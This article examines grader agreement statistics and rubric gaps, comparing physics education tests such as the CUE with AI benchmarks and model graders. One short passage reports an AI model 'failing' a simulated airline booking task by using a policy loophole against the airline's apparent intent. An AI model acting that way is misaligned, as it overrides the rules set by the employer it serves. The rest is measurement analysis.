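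These figures include the 11 training exams, which makes them slightly too favourable. For example, if the graders agreed on a scoring element in 81 of the 90 exams (90%), including all 11 training exams, they agreed in 70 of the other 79 (89%). In *Validation of a Conceptual Assessment Tool in E&M II*, an earlier report of the same check, Ryan, Astolfi and colleagues specify that the reliability figures use scores from before the graders discussed their disagreements. The graders later went over eight of the 47 scoring elements, and the mean absolute difference in totals fell to 1 point, but that figure no longer measures independent grading.

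The untrained outside instructor who graded 15 of his own students obtained a class average within 1% of the developers'. The differences on single items were typically 1% or 2%, with only one above 10%. The close match between class averages shows that he was about as strict as the developers, but not that he gave each student the same score they did, because marks that are too high for some students can offset marks that are too low for others.

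Caballero and colleagues compared a trained grader with an untrained one on 100 students' CCMI tests. The mean absolute difference in total scores was 3.5 points out of 100. On every question, the graders gave exactly the same score to at least half the students, but the questions on common differential equations and on splitting vectors into components had noticeably lower kappas than the rest.

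| Test | Graders | Exams | Mean absolute difference in totals | Totals within 5 points | Totals more than 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUE | Two trained | 36 | about 3.2 (estimated) | 76% | 0 |
| CURrENT | Two, after discussing 11 exams | 90 | 3 | 86% | 2 |
| CCMI | One trained, one untrained | 100 | 3.5 | 79% | 2 |

The CUE estimate assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. The totals are about equally reliable on all three tests, despite their very different rubrics. The CCMI totals were this reliable even though one grader had no training, which is some support for its simpler rubric, but that grader may have been unusually careful.

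Agreement on the CCMI looks far worse when measured by kappa. For exact totals, kappa was only 0.23, because graders who differ by even half a point on a long test count as disagreeing completely. Caballero and colleagues therefore grouped the totals into ranges. Kappa rose to 0.47 with ranges of two points, about 5% of the test, and to 0.64 with ranges of four points. Wider ranges usually raise kappa, so the result depends heavily on the width chosen, which is unrelated to how the graders scored.

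The ICC would suit these totals better, and it can be roughly estimated from the published figures. The mean squared difference between the graders was about 3.5² + 2.7², or 19.5, where 2.7 is the SD of the absolute differences. If each grader contributed half of it, the error variance is about 10. Scores in the wider group of 462 students had a variance of about 460, judging by the reported uncertainty in their average. The ICC is then roughly 1 − 10/460, or 0.98. Unlike the 0.23 for the same graders, it reflects how small their disagreements were compared with the differences between students.

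Kappa works well for a single question with few possible scores. Doughty and Caballero report a kappa of 0.95 for the CCMI question about the particle between two objects, where three untrained graders gave the same score to 24 of 25 answers.

### Why totals agree better than single questions

On the CUE, graders differed more than three times as much on single questions as on total scores. A grader who is generous on one question may be strict on the next, and the two differences then partly cancel in the total.

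How much they cancel is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose all 19 questions count equally, the differences on them are independent, and each has an SD of 12.3. The total is then the average of the 19 scores, and the SD of the difference in totals is

12.3 / √19 = 2.8

The actual figure was 3.7. The comparison is only rough, because the real test departs from the simplified case in several ways:

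- The questions are worth different numbers of points. Disagreements on a few heavily weighted questions have less chance to cancel.
- Some questions had much larger SDs than others. Independent differences add up by their variances, so a simple average of the SDs gives too low a starting figure.
- Chasteen and Pollock left blank answers out of the question figures but included them in the totals. Both graders presumably give a blank 0, which brings the totals closer together.

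The differences may also be correlated across questions. If a grader likes how a student explains things, that student may gain a little on every question. With equal weights, even an average correlation of 0.04 between the differences on pairs of questions would raise the SD of the totals from 2.8 to 3.7.

A steady difference in severity between graders doesn't average out. In a class average over 36 students, the random part of the CUE graders' disagreement shrinks to about 0.6 points, but the 1.4-point gap between them remains. A model grader's steady bias also remains when developers average its scores over thousands of AI answers. Equal leniency towards every system doesn't change their ranking, but leniency towards only one system's style can, and grading more answers won't correct it.

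### When nearly every answer meets a criterion

Suppose two graders each decide whether 200 answers meet a criterion, and they agree on 190 of them, or 95%. If each grader passes half the answers, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5, and kappa is

(0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90

If each grader passes 95% of the answers, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and kappa is

(0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

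*AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several model graders to confirm other models' failures, traces the discussion of this "paradox" to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. The counts make the paradox less puzzling. The table also includes a useless grader who passes everything, along with two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, meant to handle lopsided verdicts.

| | Both graders pass 50% | Both graders pass 95% | One passes 95%, the other passes everything |
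|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both pass | 95 | 185 | 190 |
| Answers both fail | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Answers they disagree on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

When two graders each pass 95% of 200 answers, each fails 10, but in this case they agree on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them fails. Kappa is low because they rarely agree about failures, which should worry anyone who wants to find failures. PABAK doesn't reflect this problem because, for yes-or-no verdicts, it is twice the percent agreement minus 1. AC1 even gives the useless grader the highest score.

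Papers differ on whether to report kappa when verdicts are lopsided. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are lopsided by design, and reports percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with psychosis, uses kappa because most verdicts were expected to be negative. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both kinds of figure, so that readers can tell inconsistent grading from an effect of lopsided verdicts. Reporting both is the safest of these choices, especially if the paper also prints the counts.

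The problem grows as AI systems improve, because strong systems meet most of the criteria. Take a model grader that gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, whether or not the answer really meets the criterion:

| | System that meets 50% of criteria | System that meets 95% of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa against the correct verdicts | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Share of criteria the grader marks as met | 50% | 86% |
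| Share of reported failures that are wrong | 10% | 68% |

The grader performs no worse in the second column, but its verdicts are much less useful. A developer who reads the strong system's reported failures to find what needs fixing would mostly be reading the grader's mistakes. A kappa measured on last year's models is therefore a poor guide to how well the same grader will work on this year's.

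### How recent AI papers report agreement

Two papers checked a model grader's yes-or-no verdicts against human ones. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 649 open-ended questions on Chinese law, with 12,337 criteria written by legal experts. For the check, three experts graded six models' answers to 50 of the questions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train models on mathematics problems. Two of its authors judged 664 criteria across 100 solutions that a model produced during training.

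| | LexRubric | Step-wise Rubric Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Percent agreement with humans | 79.4% | 89.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.589 | 0.76 |
| Chance agreement implied by these figures | about 50% | about 55% |

The last row comes from solving the kappa formula for p_e. In both papers, p_e is close to the 50% that evenly split verdicts would produce, so LexRubric's kappa is lower because the legal grader disagreed with humans about twice as often, not because its verdicts were lopsided. That doesn't necessarily make it a worse grader, since checking whether a solution contains a certain algebraic step may be easier than judging whether legal advice is adequate.

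The overall kappa for the mathematics grader may still hide poor agreement on some criteria. Its rubrics mix recommended steps with "pitfalls" (common mistakes). In solutions with the correct final answer, the grader found 74.2% of the recommended steps but only 2.5% of the pitfalls. A grader that never looked for pitfalls would give the same verdict on nearly all of them. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the problem with two invented criteria. One applies to 80% of answers and has a kappa of 0.9, and the other applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. The two kappas average 0.55, but they estimate that pooling all the verdicts into one calculation gives about 0.85. Graders then get credit for knowing that one criterion is usually met and the other rarely is, which they could know without reading the answers. In the psychosis study, three model graders had an average kappa of 0.66, but the values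 for individual graders and criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

The 664 verdicts on 100 solutions are less informative than 664 separate observations, because a grader that misunderstands a solution may get several criteria wrong at once. The margin of error on 89.3% would be about 2.4 percentage points if the verdicts were independent, but about 3.4 if verdicts on the same solution had a correlation of 0.2. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend calculating the margin by resampling whole answers rather than single verdicts.

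Xie and colleagues also had the grader judge ten of the solutions ten times each, and its verdicts on the criteria matched 98.3% of the time. Repeating a verdict is much easier than matching a human's. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model graders and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent over repeated runs but clearly favoured answers in one position when comparing pairs.

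LexRubric also shows that graders can often disagree on single criteria and still rank systems similarly. The model grader's and the experts' rankings of the six systems had an average Spearman correlation of 0.886 and put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order. When Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen3.6-27B with three other model graders and ranked all 18 systems in the benchmark, the correlations were at least 0.996. Disagreements over single criteria had largely cancelled out, as they do in CUE totals. But the ranking of 18 was also easy to reproduce because the systems' scores ranged from 6% to 75%. The paper's own analysis could not separate the top two systems, which were 0.09 percentage points apart.

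Percent agreement and kappa can come from different sets of answers. On MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between pairs of AI answers, Norman and colleagues found 85% agreement but a kappa of about 0.48. With two evenly used verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Balanced labels keep chance agreement as low as possible, rather than raising it as Norman and colleagues suggest. A likelier reason for the low kappa is that their percent agreement leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the best grader had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that evenly used verdicts would give.

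Rao and Callison-Burch found that the 24 papers they examined rarely explained how ties, invalid outputs and refusals to judge were handled. When a model grader answers "cannot assess", researchers can drop the case, count it as "not met", or treat it as a third verdict. Dropping it tends to leave cases that are easier for the grader to judge. Counting it as "not met" takes points from the answer if the criterion describes something good, but helps the answer if the criterion describes a fault.

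### What "substantial" agreement means

Many papers turn kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

By this scale, agreement is "moderate" for LexRubric's grader and "substantial" for the mathematics grader. For the CCMI's totals, it rises from "fair" to "moderate" to "substantial" as the ranges get wider. Papers also use these words differently. *AdversaBench* calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate", and *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how models clarify scientific tasks, describes agreement on two main measures as "substantial", although kappa for one of them was 0.47.

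A single cut-off has similar problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a model grader as reliable if kappa is above 0.6 and agreement with humans is above 80%. LexRubric's grader narrowly misses both thresholds. The pair of graders who agreed on 95% of answers and gave nearly all of them a passing grade would also fall short, because their kappa is too low. The grader who was wrong one time in ten would count as reliable when grading the weak system's answers but not the strong system's.

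A label also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. The CCMI's "almost perfect" 0.95 is based on 25 answers to one question. If graders agree on 24 of 25 answers, their long-run agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. A label doesn't measure validity either, since graders who all followed the careless "symmetry" rubric would also earn "almost perfect".

It is more useful to compare a model's kappa with how well people agree on the same answers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does this by calculating how far a model's average kappa is from the human average of 0.801. The models it accepts as human-like had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816, a narrow range that includes the boundary between "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement. For LexRubric, a kappa of 0.589 would be excellent if the legal experts agreed with one another only that well, but disappointing if their own kappa was 0.85.

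Agreement has to be measured the same way for people and models. Researchers often combine several people's scores into one and compare the model with that. Combining removes some individual errors, so a model can agree more closely with the combined score than two people agree with each other, without being a better grader. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) instead puts each human grader in the model's place in turn, and also compares the model with each human separately.

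## Correct answers that a rubric fails to credit

Graders who read a rubric the same way can agree closely even when the rubric omits a correct answer. Zwolak and Manogue found this problem when they gave the CUE, written at Colorado, to Oregon State University students who had learned electrostatics in a different order.

When Zwolak and Manogue graded Oregon State students' answers to the CUE, they noticed many that didn't fit Colorado's rubric, including some they considered correct. Oregon State reorganised its upper-level physics courses in 1997 around ideas such as symmetry and energy. Its students learn about electric potential before electric fields, and they practise more on charge distributions without convenient symmetry. Some of the CUE's topics come up only in the final year, so Zwolak and Manogue gave students 12 of the 17 questions after their first electromagnetism courses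 and the full test about a year later.

### The superposition question

Question 5 shows a solid, evenly charged sphere with a spherical cavity away from its centre. Students explain how they would find the electric field, E, or the potential, V, at a distant point. The easiest method is superposition, which treats the object as a complete sphere plus a smaller sphere of opposite charge where the cavity is. From outside, each sphere acts like a point charge at its own centre, so

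V = k(Q₁/d₁ − Q₂/d₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the sizes of the two charges, d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two centres, and k is a constant. The field is also a sum of two terms, added as vectors. Subtracting the charges and treating what remains as one sphere gives the wrong result, because the two centres are in different places.

The rubric appears in an earlier paper on this question by Zwolak, Kustusch and Manogue, *Re–thinking the Rubric for Grading the CUE* (2013):

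| What the student writes | Points |
|---|---|
| Chooses superposition | 3 |
| Chooses integration or a dipole | 1 |
| Superposes charges but not fields | 1 |
| Mentions only Gauss's law, or the total charge of the sphere with its cavity | 0 |
| Names the two oppositely charged spheres | 1 extra (0.5 without "oppositely") |
| Explains how to use the two spheres to solve the problem | 1 extra |

The rubric's full answer uses Gauss's law to find the field of each sphere. It never mentions the potential, although the question allows it. The rubric also has no rule for answers that don't make clear what the student wants to add. One sample exam for training graders contained the answer "It could be easy to subtract the off-centered spherical cavity", after a vague mention of superposition. This answer earned 4 of the 5 points, even though the student might have meant to subtract fields, potentials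 or charges.

The Oregon State researchers therefore sorted answers by what the student was adding: electric fields (A), potentials (B), apparently charges (C), or something unclear (D). Within each category, they recorded whether the student used the word "superposition". Irrelevant answers, blanks and "I don't know" had separate codes. Zwolak and Manogue's 2015 comparison gave these results:

| | Colorado | Oregon State |
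|---|---|---|
| Tests examined | 68 | 86 |
| Relevant answers (A to D) | 37 | 37 |
| Relevant answers with the word "superposition" | 81% | 22% |
| Correct answers (A or B) with the word "superposition" | 82% | 23% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all students | about 15% | about 15% |
| Correct answers, as a share of relevant answers | about 30% | about 30% |

Students at the two universities were about equally likely to give a correct answer, but they described it differently. In the slightly different sample used in 2013, 11% of Oregon State's relevant answers used potentials, compared with 3% of Colorado's. Colorado's students had learned the vocabulary that Colorado's graders were looking for. Zwolak and colleagues point out that Colorado's teaching materials stress the word "superposition" and that some of its classroom questions resemble the CUE's.

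The new categories also revealed a weakness in both groups. In almost 70% of relevant answers, students either added charges or didn't make clear what they were adding. Such answers could earn nearly full marks under the original rubric, so some students' scores were too high, while others' may have been too low.

### Symmetry arguments and short explanations

Question 16 asks whether a given arrangement of charges has a dipole moment of zero. For full credit, students must say that the arrangement contains dipoles pointing in opposite directions, whose moments add up to zero. At Oregon State, 17.1% of students appealed to symmetry without further explanation. They had just taken a course called "Symmetries", where such arguments were common. Zwolak and Manogue suggest they may have thought no more was needed.

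Symmetry can justify the answer. The dipole moment is the sum of each charge multiplied by its position, p = Σqr. If every charge has an equal partner at the opposite point, each qr cancels against q(−r), and p is zero. A student has to specify this kind of symmetry, because if one half of an arrangement merely mirrors the other, only the part of p perpendicular to the mirror cancels. A complete symmetry argument deserves full marks even without any mention of pairs of dipoles, but the word "symmetry" alone probably doesn't.

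The rubric accounts for only part of the low scores on this question. Oregon State's average was 7.2%, and about 42% of students left the question blank or wrote "I don't know". Even if every bare symmetry argument had received full credit instead of none, the average would have risen only to about 24%.

On the Gauss's law question, about a sphere whose charge density varies with distance from the centre, Oregon State's students earned 70.2% of the credit for the method but only 27% for the explanation. Zwolak and Manogue suspect that many understood the reasoning but didn't write it in the form the rubric required. One reason they suspect this is that students scored higher when they could choose from a list, but recognising a good explanation is easier than writing one. Chasteen and Pollock also found a large gap between answers and explanations in every course they examined, so the gap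 at Oregon State is weak evidence of a fault in the rubric.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a missing answer

The superposition question suggests a general argument about rubrics:

1. Developers base a rubric on the answers they have seen, usually from one group of respondents.
2. Another group can express the same understanding in a different way.
3. Graders who follow the rubric closely will deny credit to those answers in the same way.
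4. Agreement statistics compare graders with one another, so they cannot show that the graders are all wrong.

If two graders read Colorado's rubric strictly and credited superposition only when a student used the word, they would agree on every answer at both universities, for a kappa of 1. The published percentages imply about 13 correct answers at Oregon State, three of which use the word, and 11 at Colorado, nine of which use it. The graders would therefore wrongly reject 10 of the 13 at Oregon State, but only two of the 11 at Colorado.

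AI graders are also limited by their rubrics. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of rubrics for legal work, notes that an evaluator "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". Adding graders won't help if they all use the same rubric.

The third premise doesn't always hold. If a rubric has no rule for an answer, graders have to improvise, and they may disagree. Low agreement on a question can therefore mean that the rubric is incomplete. But training can raise agreement without filling the gap. Once graders have learned from a sample exam that a vague mention of superposition earns 4 points, they are likely to agree on the next answer like it. Scores given before graders discuss their differences are more useful for finding gaps in the rubric, as are scores from people who know the subject but not the rubric.

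The Oregon State data support the second premise, although the samples were small. With 37 relevant answers from each university, the gap of 59 percentage points in the use of "superposition" has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The finding that both groups were correct equally often is less certain, because the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, which is large compared with a rate of 15%. Zwolak and Manogue also don't report whether independent graders would sort answers into the new categories the same way.

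A stronger objection is that the test worked well overall, but a rubric can be unfair to some students without changing the overall pattern of results. On the full test, Oregon State's students found mostly the same questions hard as Colorado's did, and the two averages were within 10 percentage points of each other on 11 of the first 12 questions, including the one on superposition. Zwolak and Manogue take this as evidence that the CUE is robust. On the earlier, shorter test, however, about ten of the 86 Oregon State students gave a correct superposition answer without using the word "superposition". If each had lost all 3 points for the method, the class average on the question would have fallen by only 7 percentage points.

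Based on that estimate, even the strictest reading of the rubric would have taken a large share of the marks on this question from only a few students, and the comparison between universities would have changed little. The researchers didn't calculate how many points students actually lost because of the wording, and many graders would probably have accepted a clear description of the method without its name.

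### How AI answers can differ from the expected ones

AI systems don't take courses, but their answers can differ from what a rubric's author expected for similar reasons, the simplest of which is notation. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from PHYBench, a set of physics problems for AI systems, about the tension in a rope around three balls. The benchmark's reference answer was √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but a program that compared how they were written gave the model zero. The program is perfectly reliable in the narrow sense that it would give the same score every time.

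An AI system may also use a valid method that the benchmark's designers didn't foresee. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on it in late 2025. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a note by the Princeton team that runs the evaluation, the model often used a correct technique slightly different from the one the team expected, and the automatic grader marked it wrong. Other correct answers failed because of tiny rounding differences or ambiguous instructions. After the team checked the failures by hand and removed one task that was no longer possible, the score rose to 95%.

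Software tests can be too narrow in the same way. SWE-Bench Pro asks AI systems to add features to existing programs, then runs tests on the new code. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), reviewers estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests rejected working code because they required details of the original programmers' solution that were missing from the instructions. Programmers on real projects had written these tests to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

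The AI system may also know more than the person who wrote the reference answer, or make fewer mistakes. Ansari and colleagues give an example from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of difficult expert-written questions. The question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles are between stars in the sky. The reference answer was −√2 because of an arithmetic slip, and GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered 2 − √2. The ratio can't be negative, because a cosine is never greater than 1, so graders could have caught the error if they had been asked to check the reference answer as well as the model's.

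In another case, a question from the undergraduate benchmark UGPhysics asked whether a weakly damped oscillator can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than a critically damped one. The reference answer was "no", but the model correctly answered "yes". A weakly damped oscillator can reach equilibrium sooner and then pass through it. Textbooks teach that critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, but the question didn't rule out overshooting. A rubric author who learned the textbook rule could easily miss this difference, much as Colorado's rubric didn't account for potentials.

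Some rejected work is harder to classify as correct or incorrect. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 "failed" a simulated airline booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The policy barred changes to basic economy tickets, and using the loophole went against its apparent intent. The rubric was too narrow if the task is meant to test helpfulness, but failing the model was reasonable if the task is meant to test whether an agent respects an employer's rules.

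### How common the errors are

Ansari and colleagues' audit is the most detailed evidence from physics. They collected 250 answers by GPT-5.6-Sol that four benchmarks had marked wrong, and had physics PhD students find out why:

| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer marked wrong | Model's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
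| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections, or 5%, were the model's mistakes. The 95 answers in the fourth column were clearly correct but lost credit. The 143 in the third column are less clear-cut, because some of those questions had no single correct answer. One asked for an electron's time of flight but gave neither a distance nor a speed.

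The 5% doesn't mean that the model rarely makes mistakes, because for HLE and PHYBench the researchers checked only questions that the model had failed on up to five attempts in a row. This selection probably raised the share of faulty questions, since a faulty reference answer is likely to cause every attempt to be marked wrong, while a capable model may correct its own mistake on a later try. After the researchers removed the faulty questions and used a better grader, the model's average score rose from 47% to 79% on HLE's physics questions and from 13% to 95% on PRISM-Physics. Part of each increase comes from the change in the set of questions.

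The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them more likely to side with the model. Two reviewers examined 196 of the answers and chose the same category for only 71%. A third reviewer settled the rest. The exact split between the columns is therefore uncertain, although many of the examples are easy to check.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions and reached a similar conclusion about the reference answers. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Across eight models, accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or reference answer had been wrong. The process could favour the models somewhat, because the researchers treated strong disagreement between a reference answer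 and eight attempts by several models as a warning sign. They would be less likely to notice an error that both the question writer and the models made.

### How researchers found the errors

In most of these cases, someone found the fault by looking at answers that had failed. Zwolak and Manogue did so while grading their own students. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, reported the problems with CORE-Bench after running it with a different agent program. OpenAI first used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks, partly by examining models' failed attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision on whether it was broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. Of the benchmark's 731 tasks, 200 were judged broken in the agent-assisted review and 249 by the engineers.

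Benchmark authors can make the same check before publication. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) saw how five AI models answered their draft questions, which led many to revise the questions and sometimes their own answers. Some had already found mistakes while writing out a full solution.

Grading faults are much easier to notice when the system being tested is strong. When the Princeton team built CORE-Bench, the best agent scored around 20%. Eight of the benchmark's tasks turned out to have grading faults, but an agent that could solve only a fifth of them would have had only one or two correct answers rejected, hidden among many real failures. Once an agent could solve nearly every task, grading faults caused most of the remaining failures. The team concluded that people need to check the last 20% or so of a benchmark by hand.

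A benchmark's net error depends on both correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct, and reviewing only failed answers can fix only the first kind of mistake. Ansari and colleagues' audit runs also produced 252 accepted answers, which the reviewers didn't check, so the number of wrong answers that received credit is unknown. OpenAI's engineers looked for this second kind of mistake in SWE-Bench Pro. For 9.4% of its tasks, the fault they named most often was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature and could pass incomplete work.

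A second check can also miss an error if it relies on the same source as the first. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which AI systems apply written rules, traces errors made by both the process that generated a reference answer and the process that checked it. The two processes agree because they make the same mistake, as two graders might if they used the same incomplete rubric.

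### Searching a rubric for gaps

Reading failed answers is slow, and having a language model inspect the rubric would be easier. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), Dixit and Hosseini tried this on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' conversations with AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the test's 1,135 physician-written criteria as misaligned or too rigid. It also flagged the rubrics for 97.7% of the 525 conversations as missing a criterion that the user's request implied.

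Other models gave very different results. Five models agreed poorly about which criteria had a given fault, with average kappas between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. The same models agreed much more closely when they graded answers against the criteria, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.88. The argument from Oregon State would predict this pattern.

The high rates probably include many false alarms. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, such as deleting criteria or making them too rigid. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric or say it had none. It was right 56.7% of the time but recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

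A statistical method that measured properties of the rubrics identified the type of damage 75% of the time. However, it compared each damaged rubric with the original, and real rubric writers have no such original. Deleted criteria showed up mainly as a drop in the number of criteria, which nobody can measure for a rubric that was incomplete from the start. A better way to find what is missing is to use real answers from people or systems unlike those the rubric's author had in mind.

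### Making room for other correct answers

Several recent papers try to account for alternative solutions in the grading instructions. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, recommends dropping or giving less weight to any criterion that an answer could fail despite taking a valid alternative route. *SoK* (2026), on grading legal answers, proposes separate scoring paths for alternative solutions. For mathematical proofs, the grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) tell a model to match each step of an unfamiliar proof to the rubric step that plays the same logical role. The instructions in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describe the marking scheme as "advisory guidance, not a script".

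Model graders may not consistently follow instructions to credit unusual correct answers. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), one sometimes marked proofs down for departing from the instructor's solution. Flexible instructions also require some of the judgment that rubrics are meant to remove. Two graders may disagree about whether an unfamiliar step serves the same purpose as the expected one, so treating unusual answers more fairly can lower agreement between graders.

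Listing alternative answers in advance avoids this trade-off for those the author already knows about. CURrENT's question about the narrowing wire accepts two different arguments for a field outside the wire. Oregon State's categories for the superposition question cover both fields and potentials, whatever words a student uses. For an argument nobody has seen before, the grader still has to work out whether the physics is right.

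## Replacing free response with formats a computer can mark

A more complete rubric still needs a grader, and training a new CUE grader takes hours. Changing the question is another way to reduce disagreement between graders. Physics education researchers have turned students' written reasons into lists of options and built programs that search short answers for the right words. Many AI benchmarks go further and score only the final answer.

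### Coupled multiple response

The Colorado group rewrote the CUE as a coupled multiple-response test, in which students choose one method and then tick every reason that supports their choice. Wilcox and Pollock (2014), in *Coupled Multiple-response vs. Free-response Conceptual Assessment*, explain that they first tried ordinary multiple choice, but it didn't work because many students' explanations were partly right and a list with a single correct answer couldn't reflect that. They based the options in the new version on several semesters of written answers.

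Question 3 is the one about a charged cube and a distant point. In the free-response version, students name a method and defend it in their own words. In the new version, they choose from seven methods or "none of these", then tick any of seven reasons. The best method is a multipole expansion, which here amounts to treating the cube as a dipole. The main choices score as follows:

| Student's choice | Points |
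|---|---|
| **Multipole expansion** | 3 |
| The point is far from the cube | 1.5 |
| The cube will look like a dipole | 1 |
| The cube lacks the symmetry that other methods need | 0.5 |
| **Direct integration** (possible but harder) | 1 |
| Coulomb's law gives the field or potential as an integral | 0.5 |

The reasons for a multipole expansion can earn at most 2 points together, so the maximum is 5. A student who chooses direct integration and the matching reason gets 1.5. A student who ticks a reason that contradicts the method loses points and can usually score no more than 3. This makes guessing less effective. Random answers generated by a computer averaged 13% on the whole test, compared with 20–25% for guessing on ordinary multiple choice.

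Some scoring problems emerged only in interviews. Students who knew the right method often ticked irrelevant statements because they were true, so Wilcox and Pollock changed the scoring to ignore those ticks.

### Comparing the two versions at Colorado

Wilcox and Pollock divided two electrostatics classes into halves with similar midterm results and gave each half a different version of the test.

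| | Coupled multiple response | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 45 | 49 |
| Average score | 54.3% | 54.6% |
| Average time | 35.0 minutes | 34.8 minutes |
| Correlation with exam scores | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Each average score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a true difference of up to about 8 points in either direction is plausible. The close match also depends on the scoring, because Wilcox and Pollock chose point values that imitate the free-response rubric. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, the new version's average fell to 42.8%.

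Three of the 16 questions (3, 9 and 15) were significantly easier in the new format, but slightly lower scores on several others balanced them out. On question 3, the option "the cube will look like a dipole" seems to have led students to the right method. On question 9, about the zero point of the electric potential, students in interviews recognised good arguments that they hadn't come up with themselves. Question 15 no longer asked for an explanation.

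Answer options can also mislead students. On the superposition question, about a charged sphere with an off-centre cavity, students who took the new version were more likely to choose Gauss's law, which is the wrong answer. Interviews suggested that one of the reasons listed for choosing it was too tempting.

Wilcox and Pollock then collected results from 421 students in 15 courses at nine institutions (*Validation and analysis of the coupled multiple response Colorado upper-division electrostatics*, CUE, 2015). The average score was 52.6%. On all but one of the questions where consistency could be checked, more than half the students gave reasons that fitted their answer and none that contradicted it. Many did so even when their answer was wrong, which suggests they weren't ticking boxes at random.

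The superposition question shows why the reasons are worth collecting. Of the 191 students who correctly chose superposition, 34 (18%) also ticked a reason that implies subtracting the charges and ignoring where the cavity is, so a score based only on the method would have given them too much credit. Of the 176 who chose Gauss's law, ten ticked both of the reasons that describe the correct approach. They may have meant to apply the law to each sphere separately, and would have received too little credit.

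### Reasons missing from the list

To find out how much the options left out, Wilcox and Pollock compared them with the written explanations on the first seven free-response questions. On average, 74% of the explanations contained at least one of the reasons offered in the new version. Their figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| Content of the written explanation | Share |
|---|---|
| Only reasons on the list | 67% |
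| A reason on the list and something else | 7% |
| Only other reasons, at least partly satisfactory | 11% |
| Only other reasons, all wrong or irrelevant | 15% |

The 11% are the biggest concern for fairness. These students had a sound reason for their method, but in the new version they would have had to recognise someone else's reason or lose up to 2 of the 5 points. Any good argument missing from the rubric would also be missing from the options, so students couldn't give it and graders coun't make an exception for it. The 15% matter more to researchers, who can't discover new misconceptions when students can only choose from known ones.

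The share of missing reasons could well be higher elsewhere, because the options came from Colorado students' answers. The percentages also depend on human judgment. Two people sorted the same explanations and agreed completely on 65% of the first batch. After discussing their differences, they agreed completely on 89% of a second batch.

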